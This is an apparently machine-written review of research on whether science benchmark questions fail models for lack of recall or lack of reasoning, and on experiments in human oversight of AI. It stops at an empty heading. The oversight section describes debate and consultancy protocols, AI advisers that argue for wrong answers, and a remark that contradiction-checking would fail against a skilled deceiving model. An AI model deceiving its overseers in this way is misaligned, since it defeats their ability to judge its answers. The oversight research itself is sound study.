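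Training on mathematics helped models answer science questions partly by improving recall. Li and colleagues extracted facts from the reasoning of the math-tuned models and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. On the facts from GPQA, the original Qwen answered 72.3% correctly and its math-tuned version 73.0%. For Llama, the scores were 70.9% and 68.9%. The original models therefore seemed to know these facts about as well as the tuned ones, yet they benefited from being shown the facts the tuned models had used. On a version of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the original Qwen scored 59.0% when given facts from its own reasoning and 63.7% when given facts from the math-tuned version's reasoning.

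Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes a model better at recalling relevant knowledge it already has. Recognizing a fact among several options is easier than recalling it unprompted, so a model can pass a recognition test and still fail to use the fact to answer a question that requires it. A question can therefore be recall-bound even for a model that has the fact stored, and a longer chain of thought may help the model retrieve it.

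### When a fact is also a hint

DeepSeek-R1 had worked through the problem before the extractor listed the key facts, so the list also shows which ideas a strong solver found useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that key facts might narrow the search for a solution even for a model that already knew them.

They print the ingredients for one GPQA question, about a therapy in which a synthetic molecule makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene. The question asks whether a lariat, antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail plays no part in the therapy. DeepSeek-R1's nine ingredients include the statements that R-loops are not directly involved in this kind of gene processing and that adding a polyA tail has nothing to do with skipping sections. A reader who knew no molecular biology could cut the four options to two by matching words. Both ingredients satisfy Li and colleagues' rules because they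 are general statements, but someone writing a neutral summary of the biology would have little reason to include either.

The control with a model's own ingredients is unlikely to catch this kind of leak. For the same question, one of Qwen's ingredients is that the therapy does not involve R-loops, which directly answers the question. Showing Qwen its own conclusion would seldom change its answer, so its score would stay about the same whether or not the ingredients contained that conclusion. DeepSeek-R1's conclusions are right more often, so leaking them would raise Qwen's score.

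In another check on MMLU-Pro, Li and colleagues mixed each question's matched ingredients with those from five other questions in the same subject. The original Qwen still gained 5.9 points over its own-ingredients baseline, compared with 9.8 from the matched ingredients alone. Llama gained 10.4 points, compared with 12.8. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the ingredients convey general knowledge. But the mix still included the matched ingredients and any hints they contained. A stricter test would also give the models only the other questions' ingredients.

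Search offers a useful comparison because the text it supplies wasn't chosen by someone who already knew the solution. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a store of 380 billion words from web pages, textbooks, academic papers and other sources. Their system finds the passages most similar in meaning to a question and places up to ten of them before the question. To limit leakage of the test questions, the team removed paragraphs that closely matched them.

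On GPQA, this raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 29.9% to 32.4%, a gain of 2.5 points that removed less than 4% of its errors. The same model gained 15.4 points when Li and colleagues gave it DeepSeek-R1's ingredients. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse with the passages in all three GPQA subjects, but Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B improved from 58.1% to 63.1% on the Diamond subset.

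Later results for reasoning models were less encouraging. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, gave three reasoning models passages from CompactDS. Scores on GPQA Diamond fell from 42.7% to 31.9% for one model and from 66.9% to 60.2% for another, but rose from 43.8% to 45.8% for the third.

Several things could explain why ingredients helped so much more than search. The search may have missed the relevant facts, the passages may have distracted the model, and the ingredients may have contained hints. An experiment by Lyu and colleagues on other question sets shows how much the choice of text can matter. Their best results with ordinary retrieval raised the small Llama's average on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and a collection of admissions tests from 55.0% to 63.0%. They then scored 100 retrieved passages by how much each one increased the model's probability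 of giving the correct answer, and supplied the best three. The average rose to 71.2%, about double the gain from ordinary retrieval. Some of those passages probably contained facts that a better search would have found, but others may have made the model more likely to choose the right option without providing relevant facts.

### Advice on how to proceed

If facts help partly by suggesting a method, advice on method should help too. Wu and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write two short paragraphs for each problem, one giving background facts such as definitions, formulas and theorems, and the other describing how to approach that type of problem. Neither paragraph could include the answer or any intermediate calculation. Six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters then tried the problems with each paragraph. The problems came from GPQA Diamond, the AIME mathematics competition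 and a programming test.

Advice on method helped every model more than facts did, by 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points averaged over the three sets. The gap was small on GPQA Diamond, where the six models gained an average of 14.1 points from facts and 15.5 from advice. Both gains were much smaller on AIME, at 4.0 points from facts and 5.7 from advice, though the AIME set has only 30 problems.

The near-tie on GPQA could mean that the questions demand both knowledge and method, or that the two paragraphs often gave the same help by pointing to the right topic. Wu and colleagues note that a procedure may include a fact or a formula, and that the two kinds differ more in function than in content. The answer format may explain some of the difference between GPQA and AIME. On a multiple-choice question, a well-chosen definition can single out an option, as in the gene therapy example. AIME questions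 have whole-number answers and no options to choose from.

Advice that a strong model writes for a specific problem is also hard to obtain in practice. Wu and colleagues built a store of 32 million short procedures, extracted from other problems' worked solutions, and had models search it. Averaged over three models and six test sets, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.0%. The benefit was less consistent on GPQA Diamond. Compared with generating the same number of answers without retrieval and keeping the ones with the shortest reasoning, using the retrieved procedures improved two models' scores by 1.8 and 3.8 points and lowered the third's by 2.5.

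Kim and colleagues reduced the risk of hints by supplying facts written without access to the new question. They started from existing exam questions and wrote down the knowledge each one required. From that knowledge they built 287 new questions at levels A2 and A3. For each new question, they gave eight models three facts drawn from the same knowledge.

With these facts, seven of the eight models scored between 83.3% and 100% on the A2 questions, while scores on the A3 questions ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Kim and colleagues then added statements about how the facts relate, such as which is the rule and which is the exception. This raised every model's A3 score, by 2.9 to 15.3 points. In this trial, the labels predicted how well models would do with the facts alone, although they had been a poor guide to individual errors.

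The same questions were also far easier for some models than for others. Without any help, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 92.3% of the A3 questions correctly, while Aya Expanse 32B, an older multilingual model, answered 23.4% correctly. Most of those questions were neither recall-bound nor reasoning-bound for GPT-6.1 Sol, because it answered them correctly.

### From small models to human non-experts

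Supplying facts removed about 18% of Qwen's errors on GPQA and 21% of Llama's, but these percentages don't estimate how much of GPQA is recall-bound for people. They also don't carry over from one model to another. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the factual paragraph raised GPQA Diamond scores by 22.3 points for the original Llama 3.1 and by 6.5 points for QwQ-32B, which was much stronger to begin with. Current leading models get so few Diamond questions wrong that supplying facts could raise their scores only slightly.

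GPQA's non-experts might benefit more from the ingredients than the small models did. Many of them could probably follow a derivation that a model with 7 billion parameters cannot. If they lacked the right fact, supplying it could correct many of their wrong answers.

The non-experts might also benefit less. Qwen and Llama were trained on at least a little text from every field in GPQA, and they recognized about 70% of the facts that Li and colleagues tested them on. A physicist who reads nine sentences about gene processing may not know what many of the terms mean. Because the non-experts could search the web, much of an ingredient's value to them might come from learning which fact to look for. That would make the effect of the hint harder to separate from the effect of the fact.

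Li and colleagues tested only models. A comparable trial with people would need to vary who chose the facts as well as whether people received them. One group could have web access alone, a second could also receive facts from other questions in the same subject, a third could receive the ingredients for the question itself, and a fourth could receive a short summary of the topic by an expert who had not seen the question. If the summary helped nearly as much as the ingredients, missing knowledge would more likely explain the non-experts' failures. If only the ingredients helped, the benefit might come from having someone else decide which facts matter, which often takes expertise.

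## Does extra thinking help because the items need reasoning?

The two remedies for a failed question are supplying facts and allowing more working steps. Allowing more steps is easy to try on current AI models, because many have a setting for how much chain of thought they write before answering. Developers call this text "thinking" and the setting a "thinking budget" or "reasoning effort". A researcher can ask the same model the same question at low and high effort and see whether the answer improves.

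Li and colleagues argue that if extra thinking helps a model answer a question, the question probably needed more inference, since the model had the same knowledge with and without the extra thinking. This argument is attractive because it needs no labels, lists of facts or human experts. But it assumes that a model can use whatever knowledge it has stored, however little it writes.

### A question set built on this argument

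Li and colleagues began with SciReas, a collection of 15,567 questions from ten science benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They had chosen questions that seemed to need both specialist knowledge and several steps, but some still needed little deduction once a solver recalled the right fact. To find the questions that needed more reasoning, they ran two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, at low and high effort. High effort cost about eight times as much per question for o3-mini and six times for o4-mini. They kept every question that at least one model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. The resulting set, SciReas-Pro, has 1,260 questions, or 8% of the collection.

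One chemistry question that passed involves 49 grams of potassium chlorate. The solver has to calculate how much oxygen the compound releases, identify an unnamed metal as aluminum and convert quantities to moles. A question that did not pass asks which of four molecules has a particular symmetry, and solving it is mostly a matter of recalling each molecule's structure. The first question also requires some recall, because the solver has to recognize aluminum from a description of its properties.

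Li and colleagues then checked why the low-effort answers had failed. GPT-4.1 compared each wrong answer with the correct high-effort one and attributed 91% of the failures to reasoning rather than knowledge. The researchers judged a sample of 80 themselves and attributed 90% to reasoning. However, the prompt given to GPT-4.1 had already described the questions as "reasoning-intensive". It is also hard to tell from a written answer whether the model failed to recall a fact or skipped a step.

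In a second check, GPT-4.1 compared selected questions with unselected ones and judged the selected question more reasoning-intensive 71% of the time. Its instructions listed "deep domain knowledge application" as a sign of reasoning intensity, so this check did not fully separate reasoning from knowledge either.

Effort made more difference to other models' scores on the selected questions. GPT-5 scored 3.01 points higher at high effort than at low effort on SciReas, and 12.22 points higher on SciReas-Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap grew only from 0.35 to 2.30 points, although high effort cost nearly twelve times as much. Li and colleagues also selected questions with a different model, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, by switching its thinking off and on. This produced 3,208 questions, and the gaps between other models' low and high settings again widened.

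Extra thinking therefore helps on these questions even for models that weren't used to choose them. This doesn't show that it helps through reasoning, because if thinking helped models recall facts, choosing questions for that reason would also widen GPT-5's gap.

### How many questions pass by luck?

These models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Let *a* be the chance of a right answer at low effort and *b* the chance at high effort. With one attempt at each setting, the question passes if the model gets it wrong at low effort and right at high effort, which has probability (1 − *a*)*b*. If the model is right half the time at both settings, the question passes a quarter of the time, even though the extra effort makes no difference.

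SciReas-Pro gives each question two chances to pass, one with each model. If both models are right half the time and their attempts are independent, a question has a 1/4 chance of passing with each model and a 1 − (3/4)², or 44%, chance of passing with at least one. The table gives the figures for other cases.

| Chance of a right answer at low effort | Chance at high effort | Passes with one model | Passes with at least one of two models |
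|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing among four options) | 25% | 19% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 44% |
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 59% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 96% |

Questions that change in the other direction, from right at low effort to wrong at high effort, give an estimate of how much luck is involved. The chance of such a change is *a*(1 − *b*), and

(1 − *a*)*b* − *a*(1 − *b*) = *b* − *a*.

If extra effort makes no difference, about as many answers should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so only a surplus of improvements is evidence that effort helps. On SciEval, one of the ten benchmarks, o3-mini's score fell slightly with more effort, from 83.8% to 83.4%. Any SciEval questions that o3-mini contributed to SciReas-Pro were therefore roughly matched by others that it got wrong only with more effort. On SciBench, a set of college-level problems, its score rose from 46.0% to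 66.3%, so many of the improvements there must have come from the extra effort.

Repeated trials would remove most of the lucky passes. If the rule required three failures at low effort and three successes at high effort, a question that a given model had a 50% chance of answering correctly at either setting would pass only once in 64 tries. A question whose chance of a right answer rose from 10% at low effort to 90% at high effort would still pass 53% of the time.

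Luck in o3-mini's and o4-mini's answers alone can't explain why GPT-5's gap quadrupled. But the selection may also have widened the gap by removing questions that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. A small improvement in ability, whether from better inference or better recall, changes scores most on questions of middling difficulty.

### Which subjects gain most?

If thinking helps mainly with inference, it should help most on questions that require calculation. Li and colleagues sorted the SciReas questions by whether they contained numbers, a rough sign of calculation, ignoring numbers in names such as H2O. Extra thinking helped more on the questions with numbers, which made up 64% of the questions they sorted but 93% of SciReas-Pro.

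The other 88 questions in SciReas-Pro may depend more on knowledge. The original Qwen2.5 answered 11 of them correctly. It answered 12 after training on worked solutions in mathematics, and 21 after training on worked solutions in science and technology. A small Llama model answered 12 originally, 12 after the mathematics training, and 14 after the science and technology training. These counts are too small to be conclusive, but the rule may have included some questions for which science knowledge helps more than practice in mathematical reasoning.

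*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* reports a similar contrast between subjects on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning models scored more than 25 percentage points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. It concludes that step-by-step solutions help greatly in physics but less in the other two subjects. The models' reasoning was longest in chemistry, which the paper treats as a sign that they were struggling.

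The biology result is weak evidence because Diamond has only 19 biology questions, so each one changes the score by over 5 points. The 25-point gap between physics (86 questions) and chemistry (93 questions) is much too large to be chance, but it is a difference in accuracy between subjects and doesn't measure how much thinking helps. The study compared reasoning models with other models, which may also differ in knowledge, rather than turning thinking on and off in the same model.

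The long thinking on chemistry also doesn't show that those questions are recall-bound. A model might write a long chain of thought and still answer wrongly because it tries and fails to recall a reaction, or because it has to work through many possible products and makes a mistake.

More recently, *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes 820 original problems designed to need little specialist knowledge. Most combine widely available facts with several demands, such as following constraints and keeping track of changes. The researchers varied the thinking budgets of 11 models. In several model families, the highest budget beat the lowest by 0.6 to 0.9 units on an ability scale where the whole leaderboard spans about 3 units, with diminishing returns as the models wrote more. Because the problems largely avoid obscure facts, gains of this size are good evidence that thinking often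 helps with inference.

Even here, some of the benefit could come from recall. One GIM problem presents a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the United States introduced those only in 1963, so the letter is probably fake and the meeting may never have happened. Patel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to noticing the error rather than to a long chain of inference. A model that solves the problem only with more thinking may have had time to question the letter or to recall when ZIP codes were introduced.

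### Thinking also improves recall

The mitochondrial question from the first section shows the problem with assuming that the knowledge was available at both effort levels. A model with the right fact stored might still apply the standard genetic code at low effort and answer "two". At high effort, it might list exceptions to the code in its chain of thought, mention that UGA means tryptophan in mitochondria, and reach the right answer. The question would pass the SciReas-Pro rule, even though giving the model that one fact would have been enough at low effort.

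In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with simple factual questions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking off and on, and without web search. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, and from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow fixed templates.

Thinking improved accuracy for all three models on both sets. The researchers also sampled up to 100 answers per question and estimated the chance of getting at least one right answer in a given number of attempts. The advantage of thinking often grew with more attempts, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled the success rate. So thinking did more than make already likely answers slightly more likely.

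Counting the best of several attempts is informative here because the questions have no answer options. On GPQA Diamond, random guessing among four options would get at least one of five attempts right on 76% of the questions. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* reports that GPT-4o's best of five came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average score, and concludes that a conventional model is very likely to find a successful line of inference. That average was only about 78%, so random guessing could have done as well.

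If thinking helped by breaking complex questions into steps, those questions should have gained more than simple ones. SimpleQA-Verified labels the questions that require reasoning or several steps, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that these benefited more than the rest. About 90% of the questions need only one step, so the complex group was small and its estimates were imprecise. A fairer test would compare a simple and a complex question about the same fact.

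Researchers propose two ways in which thinking could help with recall. The first is by giving the model more computation before it answers, regardless of the content of the thinking. A language model performs a certain amount of computation for each token, or short piece of text, so a longer chain allows more. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the improvement did not come only from switching thinking on.

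Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so the meaningless text recovered roughly three-quarters or more of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. It fell short of ordinary thinking when the researchers counted success over many attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as the meaningless text grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

The second mechanism, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, depends on the content of the thinking. Writing down related facts may make the right one easier to recall. To test this, they extracted the facts from each chain of thought, removed any statement that linked an answer to the question, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking off. This worked better than meaningless text of about the same length, and it recovered most of the benefit of thinking over many attempts.

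For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also succeeded with thinking off when it was given the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. Listing the kings in order takes several steps, so the example isn't purely a case of better access to an isolated fact. But each step is recall, and a person who was told the tenth king's name could answer without listing the others.

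Recalled facts can also mislead. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact the researchers could check in the thinking was correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions probably produced more errors in both the thinking and the answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

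Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure how often models have a fact stored but cannot use it, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they showed the model the article text leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the missing name, date or other detail, with thinking off. They then asked about the same fact without the article, in both directions and with two phrasings for each. For instance, a model might have to name the club where Oasis played its first gig, and the band that played its first gig at that club.

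GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, as measured by this test. Without thinking, frontier models still failed to reliably recall 25% to 33% of the facts. Across the models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but did not recall directly. The recall test was strict, since a model had to answer all four questions correctly more than half the time. Even so, the result contradicts the assumption that stored knowledge is equally available at every level of effort. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that training in mathematical reasoning helped models recall science facts they already had.

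These experiments mostly compare no thinking with some thinking, while SciReas-Pro compares a little thinking with a lot, which favors SciReas-Pro. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer thinking did not consistently improve reasoning models' factual answers. Switching thinking on did help, as the accuracy figures below show. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, while FRAMES often requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

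| Model | SimpleQA, thinking off | SimpleQA, thinking on | FRAMES, thinking off | FRAMES, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |

Three of the four models gained more on FRAMES, so complexity may predict the benefit of thinking better than Gekhman and colleagues' small sample suggests. However, some of GPT-5's gain may have come simply from refusing fewer questions. If every response that was neither right nor a hallucination was a refusal, GPT-5 refused about 75% of the FRAMES questions without thinking and 20% with it.

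If much of the improvement in recall comes from the first few hundred tokens, low effort may capture it, and any further gain at high effort would more often come from reasoning. GPT-5 wrote an average of only 477 tokens of thinking on SimpleQA. But a long scientific problem can require several facts at different points, and a model may use up a low budget before it reaches the last one. So comparing low and high effort reduces the problem of recall but doesn't eliminate it.

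### Do knowledge and reasoning separate across benchmarks?

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence here that step-by-step work helps reasoning more than knowledge. They sorted 24 benchmarks by their main demand. They classed GPQA Diamond as a reasoning benchmark but noted that it also requires substantial knowledge. They tested 16 open-weight models with and without an instruction to write out their steps. The instruction raised the average reasoning score for 14 models, with a median gain of 3.6 percentage points. The average knowledge score rose for 9 models, with a median gain of 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from chance.

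This seems to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' *Thinking to Recall*, but the two studies used different kinds of questions and models. All of Wang and colleagues' knowledge benchmarks used multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so a model only had to recognize the right answer, while *Thinking to Recall* required the model to produce it. Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference: reversing the usual order of a fact made questions harder for models to answer, but didn't make the answer harder to recognize among several options. Wang and colleagues also used a prompt, mostly with models that had no separate thinking mode, while Gekhman and colleagues used models trained to think at length.

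GPQA falls between these cases. Its questions are multiple-choice, but the options may not include a fact needed halfway through a solution. A model has to recall that fact unaided, and thinking might help.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from a model's internal activity just before it began its answer. They compared the classifier with a baseline that always chose the most common option. For Qwen2.5, the classifier beat the baseline by 69 points on SciQ, a science knowledge benchmark, and by 22 on BioMixQA, a biomedical one. It won by 18 points on LogiQA, a logic benchmark, and by 11 on MathQA. For the other two models they examined, it barely beat the baseline on logic or mathematics.

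The answer was generally easier to detect in advance on the knowledge benchmarks, which fits the idea that reasoning questions depend more on work done while the model writes. But Qwen2.5's results on BioMixQA and LogiQA were close, and the experiment covered only four benchmarks. Another measure, the share of near-zero activity in the models' early layers, did not differ significantly between the two groups. Adding the same ending to every prompt changed much of the ranking, so that measure partly depended on how the questions ended.

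Extra thinking could raise a model's score on a multiple-choice reasoning benchmark by helping it compare the options rather than derive the answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced the right option with "none of the above" on MathQA and SciQ, accuracy fell by a median of 34.6 points. Adding the phrase as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Writing out the steps made some models less dependent on seeing the right option, but it didn't eliminate the dependence.

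### What a gain shows about an item

A repeatable gain from extra thinking shows that a particular model can reach the answer with more computation. To find out whether the item is recall-bound or reasoning-bound, a researcher would also have to give the model the needed facts and test it at low effort, making sure the facts don't hint at the answer.

Without that further test, how to interpret a gain depends partly on the mix of questions in the set. Suppose that high effort fixes 80% of a model's reasoning-bound failures and 40% of its recall-bound ones. If the model fails 50 questions of each kind, high effort fixes 40 reasoning-bound questions and 20 recall-bound ones, so two-thirds of the selected questions needed reasoning. If the model fails 10 reasoning-bound questions and 90 recall-bound ones, high effort fixes 8 and 36, so only 18% of the selected questions needed reasoning, even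 though high effort was still twice as effective on that kind. The same selection rule could therefore work well on physics problems but mostly select hard-to-recall facts from trivia.

The absence of a gain is just as ambiguous. The model may lack a fact that more thinking can't recover, the inference may be too hard even at high effort, or the model may already have reasoned enough at low effort. On GPQA, high effort raised o3-mini's score by 10.5 points and GPT-5's by 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 0.6. All three models answered the same questions, but Gemini already scored 80.1% at low effort, compared with 63.4% for o3-mini.

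## Can people supervise an AI that knows facts they lack?

Facts and extra thinking help a solver, but an overseer has to decide whether to accept the AI's answer. Several experiments have given people this task on questions where they mainly lacked a fact or access to a text.

Bowman and colleagues tried out sandwiching in a two-part trial, with one part using questions from MMLU and the other using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. Five people worked on each part. They answered 100 questions with help from a chat assistant, an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, and another 100 without any help, including from a search engine.

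On MMLU, participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, such as the meaning of a legal term, although some questions also required calculation. They could check the assistant's claims only against what they already knew or against its other answers. On QuALITY, they lacked the time to read the story, but they could search it for a name or a quotation and so check many of the assistant's claims in seconds.

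| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 chains of thought | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The human averages exclude one person from each group. Unaided, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both well above the model. Bowman and colleagues thought them unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Neither fitted the non-expert role in sandwiching, but the researchers acknowledge that excluding them made it harder to observe cases where the assistant doesn't help.

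One of the published conversations shows how a participant could use the assistant to fill a gap in knowledge. The participant had to choose which of four legal terms fits a deed that limits future owners of some farmland to single-family homes on lots of at least two acres. Asked to define the terms, the assistant explained that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something. Someone without legal training can classify the deed once they know that, so the question is recall-bound for them. But the participant also asked the assistant which term fitted, so they may have reached the right answer by trusting the assistant rather than by applying the definitions.

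### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People using the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone, which suggests that they could tell its good answers from its bad ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Confirmation bias*. They reanalyzed the conversations and found that MMLU participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a replication dataset from the same experimenters, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who sent more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy.

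The MMLU pattern fits a simple rule: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept what the assistant says. Let *k* be the share of questions that a person knows and *m* the assistant's accuracy. If the assistant does equally well on the questions that the person doesn't know, the rule gives

joint score = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*.

For the MMLU participants, correcting for guessing gives a *k* of (0.572 − 0.25)/0.75, or 43%. With *m* at 57.2%, the rule predicts a joint score of 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. They scored 75.4%, so they could have made the whole gain without assessing any arguments, as long as they could tell which answers they knew.

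The close match may be partly luck. If the assistant did worse on the questions that people didn't know, the rule would predict a lower score. At 45% accuracy on those questions, for example, it predicts only 69%, which would mean that participants contributed something themselves. The message counts don't show whether they did, because hard questions tend to produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. On QuALITY, the rule predicts 72%, but participants reached 76.8%. They may have gained the rest by checking claims against the story, or by getting better answers from the assistant than a direct question did.

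This rule would help little in overseeing a much more knowledgeable model. It adds *k*(1 − *m*) to the model's own score, or about 18 points for the MMLU participants. With a model that scored 95%, the same people would add about 2 points. GPQA's non-experts, who knew roughly 12% of the answers, would add only about 0.6 points to a model that scored 95%.

Bowman and colleagues also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. Participants' accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their work with the assistant, so they seem to have learned little over that time. But the feedback may have taught them early on when to trust the assistant.

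Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that showing people the correct answers can greatly affect how often an AI adviser persuades them. People discussed a series of questions with an adviser that had a record of being consistently right or consistently wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Only 5 of the 30 questions were purely factual, and most were about physics or probability, so the effect could differ when people mainly lack facts.

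### When people start close to guessing

Recchia and colleagues ran two new studies using questions few people would know the answers to, so that participants' own knowledge would be of little help.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question themselves before discussing it with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right.

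Participants scored 55% on their own, barely better than a coin toss. After the conversations they scored 71%, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting GPT-3.5's direct answer every time. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong. Given their overall score, they must have answered incorrectly in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

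Some of those 72 successes show skill in questioning the model. In 40 of them, the person caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation without clearly contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a skilled deceiver, or against a model whose false beliefs were consistent.

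Half of the participants first read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. They were more accurate than the other participants when GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

The second study gave people more time and a way to check facts. In it, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched it online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had suggested. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than GPT-4 alone.

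Some of these questions were almost purely recall-bound. One asks for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differ only in whether they use *klaku* or *krixa*, so dictionary entries for the two words would probably be enough to answer it. Many of the legal and medical questions also required people to apply a rule to a case.

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Later participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer several paragraphs long can contain many true statements, and someone who confirms three of them may trust the conclusion more, even if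 the mistake is in a statement they didn't check.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to about 90%, and the best two beat everyone in the main study. Reading the AI's answer first may have held back some capable participants, but ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not assign them to this group at random.

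### Debate about a hidden story

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Each side has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this idea on QuALITY questions. They let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judge. To get skilled debaters, they used people instead of AI systems, many of them from New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they came from the story. The judge decided when to end the debate, and lost points for each extra round.

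The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. So judges had little knowledge of their own to use, unlike Bowman and colleagues' MMLU participants.

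Judges saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%. But a dishonest consultant could leave out the passage that mattered, and dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges had failed to extract key evidence from the consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, so much of debate's advantage may have come from getting the right fact to the judge.

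Judges still had to work out what the quotations meant. The researchers used questions that required more than one or two sentences of context, so that a single quotation would rarely settle them. Judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates they got wrong.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than the humans had and was poor at defending wrong answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that making AI debaters more persuasive raised the accuracy of AI judges, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it.

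Michael and colleagues warn that their experiment covers only a "limited notion of expertise gap", and that it is unclear how the result would extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill. A quotation closes a gap in access immediately, because the judge can read it and knows it is real. If the debaters' advantage lay in a long derivation, quoting one line of it would not help the judge in the same way.

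Consultancy is also a weak baseline. A consultant is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always agrees scores only 50%. Real models choose their own answers and are often right more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol had helped human judges do better than consulting a modern frontier model that chose its own answer.

### Debate about unfamiliar technologies

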